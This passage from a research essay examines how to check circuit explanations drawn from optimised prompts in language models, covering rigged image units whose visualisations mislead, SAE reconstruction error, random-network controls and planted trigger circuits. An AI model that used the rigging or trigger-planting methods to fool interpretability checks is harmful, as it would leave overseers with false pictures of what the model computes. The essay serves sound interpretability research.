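Training needs combinations of latents that some text can activate. Most random pairs would yield no reward, so the generator would learn little from them. Training could start with the latents and edges in attribution graphs of ordinary passages, using those passages as the first examples. However, this would teach the generator about circuits the corpus already covers, and nobody knows whether the generator would then succeed with combinations it wasn't trained on.

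Variety would need its own reward as well. Eight MAEM texts for the same latent scored 2.2 on a measure of how many are effectively distinct, compared with 2.9 for corpus passages and 3.4 for examples that a language model wrote after reading 16 such passages. With eight near-copies of one question about Dallas, we couldn't tell whether the circuit handles states and capitals in general or only that question. Rewarding a set of texts for using the same edges in different contexts would address this, and a search method such as ADAPT could use the same score across its three groups.

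## How could a circuit explanation from optimised prompts be checked?

Suppose one of these searches produces ten prompts on which the Texas latents appear to activate "say Austin". An explanation based on those prompts could still mislead us for three reasons. The prompts may be so unlike ordinary text that the model handles them differently. The circuit may apply only to those ten prompts, or be so general that the model uses it for everything. The latents may also misrepresent what the model computes. Researchers have studied all three problems, though mostly on features and circuits found by other methods.

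### Does the model process optimised inputs normally?

Work on image models shows how far a visualisation can drift from a unit's normal behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, rigged an image classifier called Inception-V1. They took the activation $F$ of a unit for feathers and the activation $D$ of a unit for doughnuts. They then trained a detector $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for optimised images, which it did with 99.49% accuracy. With $k$ as a large constant, their new unit computes something like

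$$A=\text{ReLU}(D-kE)+\text{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero, so $A=F$, and for an optimised image, the second term is zero, so $A=D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a detector, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They took visualisations of its output units, each of which stands for a known class such as "cat", and measured how similar the activations were to those for photographs. We can write their scale for layer $\ell$ as

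$$q_\ell=\frac{\text{sim}_\ell(\text{visualisation, photo})-\text{sim}_\ell(\text{different classes})}{\text{sim}_\ell(\text{same class})-\text{sim}_\ell(\text{different classes})}$$

A score of 1 means the cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as the photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third.

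Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is broad for evidence from the output units of one network, and a visualisation can still give a useful label if the network processes it like a photograph only in late layers. The result is more worrying for circuit explanations, because they are supposed to describe the early and middle layers.

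There is similar evidence for language models. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared human-written prompts with optimised ones in two models from the OPT family. The prompts asked for facts, such as which continent a place is on. One optimised prompt, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", worked better than "belongs to the continent of". On a scale from 0 to 100, the MLP neurons activated by prompts of the same type had an overlap of 33 to 66. For prompts of different types it was only 13 to 26. (The types were human prompts, optimised tokens, and optimised embeddings that match no tokens.)

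These optimised prompts were gibberish. Their average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, was between 30,000 and 41,000, compared with 400 to 600 for the human prompts. A model that considered every token in the vocabulary equally likely would have a perplexity of about 50,000. The search also rewarded correct answers rather than the activation of a latent, and the larger model had more overlap between types. So we can't infer from this result how a fluent prompt for a circuit would fare in a current model, but it is a good reason to check.

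We can easily adapt this check by collecting natural passages that activate the Texas and "say Austin" latents, along with unrelated passages, and calculating $q_\ell$ for each optimised prompt in the layers between the two latents. A score near 0 would mean that the prompt is poor evidence about ordinary text. Like Geirhos and colleagues' original test, this one can only rule prompts out, since two inputs can produce similar activations by different routes. We most need optimisation when no natural passage activates both latents, but the test is least useful then because we can only compare the prompt with passages that activate one of them.

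Fluent generators may do better. The MAEM's texts matched whole activations from web text much more closely than GCG's prompts did, so they at least bring the model to a similar state at one token. This is less reassuring when the target is a single latent, because that leaves most of the activation vector unspecified.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Suppose we know which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Unless we make strong assumptions about the unit, no method can guarantee to predict whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum, even if we know that the activation is a convex function of the input. The theorem rules out only a guarantee. In practice, labels based on optimised texts do predict some activations, though they tend to be too narrow. Geirhos and colleagues recommend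 using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with dataset examples.

### Does the circuit apply to other prompts and only to this task?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across prompts and specific to a task. They used five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic, science questions and the name-completion task with Mary and John. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, an attribution method ranked the parts of the model by importance, and the top 10% formed that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of every part that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits.

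They measured consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit. For specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit, then each of the other tasks' circuits, and compared the drops in accuracy. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Parts of the circuit | Consistency | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
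| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The last column is a percentage of the model's normal accuracy. Circuits made of heads and MLPs are very consistent, but ablating the circuit for addition hurts another task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons or latents are specific, but most of each individual circuit is missing from the task's circuit. Circuits of heads and MLPs differed from circuits of neurons in the same way in the other four models. Li and Subramani tested latents only in Gemma.

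The averages for latents combine very different results. Consistency was 41% for addition but only 2% to 5% for Boolean logic and the two sets of science questions. A larger SAE didn't improve consistency on the three tasks where it was tested.

On the name-completion task, 256 latents appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits, yet ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top latents reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. An explanation that kept only the shared latents would therefore omit the ones that select the name.

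The choice of attribution method also matters a great deal. For the same task, the two methods found circuits of heads and MLPs with a Jaccard index of only 0.23 (the number of shared parts divided by the number that appear in either circuit). The circuits that the better-established method found for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56.

Rewording a sentence can change the latents too. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active latents before and after rewording. For transcoders in Gemma 2 2B, the average Jaccard index across layers was 0.57 after one word was replaced with a synonym, which corresponds to about 14 or 15 of the 20 latents staying the same. It was 0.31, or about 9 or 10 latents, after a language model rephrased the whole sentence. Ladner and Althoff were looking for damaging changes, so a typical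 rewording may have a smaller effect. The dictionary also isn't always the cause of the change. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's own prediction of the next token 21% of the time.

An explanation that names individual latents will therefore often not carry over, even if the model does roughly the same thing each time. Supernodes, which are groups of latents, might be more consistent, but Li and Subramani didn't test them.

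Optimised prompts can help to measure consistency, but only if the search did not select for the edge being counted. If the search rewards an edge from Texas to "say Austin", every successful prompt will contain that edge, so finding it in all ten graphs does not show how common it is. A fair count needs natural passages, or prompts optimised only to activate the first and last latents. Even then, ten prompts give only a rough estimate. If nine of them use the edge, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

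### Do the latents describe the model?

A circuit made only of SAE latents leaves out the SAE's error $e=x-\hat x$, the difference between the residual stream vector $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$. In the Gemma SAEs that Li and Subramani used, this error made up 6% of the variance at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. Because length grows with the square root of variance, the error at layer 22 was about 73% as long as a typical activation's deviation from the mean.

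The error can also distort ablations. Li and Subramani added the error back to keep the model's output the same, and held it fixed when they ablated latents. If the error contains some of the same information about Texas as the latents, the model can still use that information after the ablation, and the latents will look less important than they are.

Optimised prompts may make this worse, since a search for high activations doesn't exclude inputs that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Ladner and Althoff searched for such inputs among small changes to ordinary sentences. The largest errors they found grew in later layers and were generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs. Retraining one of GPT-2's SAEs to handle such inputs lowered the upper bound they could prove on its error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 latents could be proven to stay in the top 20. So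 a much more accurate dictionary may still not give stable labels.

We can measure the SAE's error $e$ on every optimised prompt and compare it with the error on ordinary text. We can also set $e$ to zero and run the model again. If the model stops answering "Austin", the explanation has probably left something out, although removing such a large vector could disrupt the model for other reasons. Repeating the analysis with a different dictionary, or with neurons, would help separate facts about the model from facts about one SAE.

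A more radical objection is that interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on a version of BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. It finds internal directions that correlate with whether a review is positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations also predicts this better than chance.

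Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network preserves some information about its input words. According to *Dead Salmons*, earlier researchers also found apparently interpretable SAE features in random transformers.

The causal grounding that Cardoso and colleagues claim for optimised inputs only partly guards against this. In a network with random weights, every direction also has some prompt that activates it most. GCG could search for that prompt, and a forward pass would confirm the activation. The prompt would really cause the activation, but it would reflect the random weights and nothing the network had learned.

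We can also estimate how strong a connection between latents might be by chance, using only geometry. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021. If we compare one latent's decoder direction with 16,384 random encoder directions, we should expect about one cosine more than four standard deviations from zero, meaning above 0.083 or below −0.083. A researcher who looks only at the strongest connection will therefore always find something, and a language model could probably invent an explanation for it. Real latents aren't random directions, so this is only a rough minimum standard.

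*Dead Salmons* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised version of the system and checking whether the real result is better. A completely random network is a weak baseline, so the paper also suggests milder changes, such as re-initialising one block of layers or rotating the residual stream, neither of which requires training a new model.

Even with random controls, more than one circuit can pass the same tests, because a trained network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than choosing one arbitrarily, and using more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

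### Searching for inputs that break the explanation

Anyone with the model can verify an optimised prompt's activation with a single forward pass, which is a clear advantage over a description in words. De Schamphelaere and colleagues make this argument for the MAEM's texts. For a circuit, the connections between latents still need separate tests.

The search can also look for counterexamples to the explanation, meaning inputs on which the proposed circuit and the full model disagree. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is the closest published precedent. It tested three of other researchers' published circuits and found the worst cases by sampling, without optimising any prompts.

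To run a circuit alone, they replaced the value on every connection outside it with the value from a corrupted input, which follows the same template as the normal input but has different details. They did this for every pairing of 1,000 normal and 1,000 corrupted inputs. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's, which is 0 if the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ.

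| Task | Mean divergence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a Python function's description | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the model assigns a probability of 100% to a name, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of less than one in a million. On the years task, the circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten worst cases.

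The failures on the name task often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. An average over all objects could easily hide this pattern. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A search for counterexamples should produce specific, testable leads like this one.

Their method was harsher than the original evaluations, because it mixed normal inputs with unrelated corrupted ones. On the Python task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same corrupted input, which contained a parameter called "file" that pulled the circuit towards that answer. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the replacement values as well as the circuit. An optimiser that could choose the corrupted input would probably exploit this. We could prevent it by fixing $m$ corrupted inputs $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_m$ in advance and averaging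 over them:

$$G(s)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{KL}\big(M(s)\,\|\,C(s,\tilde s_i)\big)-\lambda H(s)$$

Here $M(s)$ is the model's output on prompt $s$, $C(s,\tilde s_i)$ is the circuit's output with replacements from $\tilde s_i$, and $H(s)$ is the prompt's mean cross-entropy. With five corrupted inputs, each candidate needs six forward passes, so an 80-second ADAPT run would take about eight minutes. As far as we know, nobody has tried this with optimised prompts.

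The search must also be limited to prompts the explanation is meant to cover. For example, a circuit for state capitals should not have to account for a cake recipe. One way to limit the search is to accept only prompts that ask for a capital and activate the Dallas latents or similar city latents.

We can check single connections in an explanation by adapting the score that rewards some latents and penalises others. To test the claim that Texas and "say a capital" are together enough to activate "say Austin", we reward the first two latents and penalise the third. A fluent prompt with both inputs high and "say Austin" inactive would refute the claim as stated. The prompt might also lead to a better claim, for example if another latent turns out to suppress "say Austin" on it.

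Optimising prompts may find failures that are too rare to turn up in a sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that it takes about 31,000 independent samples to find, with 99.9% confidence, a value that only about one input in a thousand exceeds. We would still learn little from those samples about failures on one input in a million. But prompt searches often get stuck, so an optimiser's failure to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that the explanation is correct. It would help to run the same search on a circuit with one important connection deliberately removed. If the search can't expose that fault, finding no counterexample for the intact circuit is little reason to trust the explanation.

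*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that good average agreement between a circuit and the model can hide failures on individual inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that agreement on one input is weak evidence, because two very different functions can have the same value at a single point. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separately scores how well circuits agree with the model on prompts that the model gets wrong. This is a useful test for "say Austin", since many circuits would give the right capital but few would make the model's mistakes.

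Faithfulness is the usual measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but the circuit that scores higher on it sometimes does worse on new inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found this when comparing circuits of equal size from the same search method, on tasks with known reference circuits.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to prove that a circuit is robust, meaning that its output stays within a fixed distance of the model's for every point in a continuous region around some chosen inputs. Such a proof would rule out all counterexamples in the region, which no search can do. The approach fits text poorly, though, because most points near a token's embedding don't correspond to any text, and many relevant sentences lie outside the region. Verification also takes a lot of computation. Ladner and Althoff had to check each layer separately because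 their methods don't yet scale to a whole language model.

### Planting circuits with known answers

These checks could be combined into a single test of whether optimised prompts help to explain circuits, starting with cases where we already know the answer.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this for single directions with the triggers they trained into Qwen3.6-27B, such as "Norway" for the words "rage, hate, destroy". Each of the 48 changes had one direction that read the trigger from the residual stream and another that wrote the result. Given the reading direction, the MAEM named the trigger in 69% of its texts for themes such as Norway and in none for three-digit codes. The corresponding figures for corpus search were 49% and 5%. These figures count only the sign that worked better, since a direction can point either way. Counting both signs, the MAEM's 69% falls to 35%.

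We could plant circuits that respond to two triggers, "Norway" and "violin", and vary how the triggers combine. They could act as an AND, act as an OR, or add their effects, or only "Norway" could matter. The explanation would have to identify the right type. With 48 planted circuits split equally among the four types, guessing would get 12 right on average, and 19 or more only about 2% of the time.

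Training a model to show a behaviour doesn't determine how the model computes it, so we would have to confirm a planted circuit with the four-run ablation test on the planted directions before using it as an answer key. Existing SAEs wouldn't contain latents for these directions, so the search should first target the directions themselves. We could later train new SAEs and test whether the method still works with latents.

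Planted circuits may be unrealistically simple. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) offers a middle option: circuits identified in models trained to have few connections. The models learned these circuits in training, but the circuits are less certain than planted ones. The researchers acknowledge that they aren't fully faithful by the strictest test.

### Comparing against random pairs and simpler prompts

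In an ordinary model we don't know the true circuit, so we need controls. For each pair of latents that we think are connected, we could draw 20 random pairs from the same layers, with similar frequencies and dataset maxima. We would run the same search on every pair and have the same language model explain the results, without telling it which pair we suspect is connected. If raters find the random pairs' explanations just as convincing, then convincing explanations are easy to produce. We should judge the suspected pair by whether it does better than the random pairs on the ablation and prediction tests.

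With 20 random pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If we test 100 circuits, about five would reach that level by chance. A strict correction requires a p-value of 0.0005, which takes 1,999 random pairs per circuit, or about 44 hours of ADAPT runs. Comparing the average score of all 100 circuits with the average for their random pairs would take less computation, but it wouldn't show which individual circuits are real.

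We should also test whether optimisation is better than simpler ways of finding prompts. One baseline takes the best natural passages from a corpus, ranked by the same score. In the other, a language model reads labels for the latents and writes prompts to activate them. All three methods should use similar amounts of compute and give the explainer the same amount of text. A fourth condition should combine optimised prompts with corpus passages, since people would probably use them together. If the combination does no better than the corpus passages alone, the optimised prompts add nothing to the explanation, even if they activate the latents strongly.

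### Testing predictions on new text

The next step is to ablate the circuit's latents on natural passages not used in the search or the labelling. Beforehand, we should use the explanation to predict which later latents will change, in which direction and roughly by how much. For comparison, we should ablate random latents with similar activations on the same passages. We should also run the circuit ablation on unrelated tasks, following Li and Subramani, to find out whether it damages all tasks equally.

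Ablation alone can be too lenient a test. *Weight-sparse transformers* describes a stricter one, in which we claim that only certain differences in a part's activation matter and check that the others do not. For example, if we claim that "say Austin" depends only on whether the Texas activation is above some threshold, then replacing that activation with any other realistic value above the threshold should not affect the result. We can take these values from other passages.

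For rare pairs, there may be no natural passages with both latents active, but the explanation can still be tested on passages with only one. If the circuit is an AND, that latent alone shouldn't activate the target. This test could refute the explanation but not confirm it, because latents unconnected to the target wouldn't activate it either.

Finally, someone who hasn't seen the prompts or the graph should use the explanation to predict new cases. This is close to the standard in Geirhos and colleagues' theorem, which is whether a visualisation lets us predict responses to new inputs. The predictor could be a person or a language model, and a second predictor should answer the same questions without the explanation. This control is essential because anyone who knows American geography can predict "Austin" without knowing about the circuit.

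The questions should therefore test what the explanation adds. For instance, what happens if we ablate the Texas latents on a question about the state containing Houston, and on a text that has already mentioned Austin several times? An explanation with both the two-step route and the copying route predicts a large drop in the first case and a small one in the second. The test should also include the counterexamples from the adversarial search and prompts that the model gets wrong.

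The test needs many cases to detect a modest benefit. If predictors are right 70% of the time with the explanation and 60% without it, and each group answers 200 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 19 percentage points. Asking twenty questions about each of ten circuits would give a wider interval, because answers about the same circuit tend to be right or wrong together. It would be better to ask a few questions about each of many circuits.
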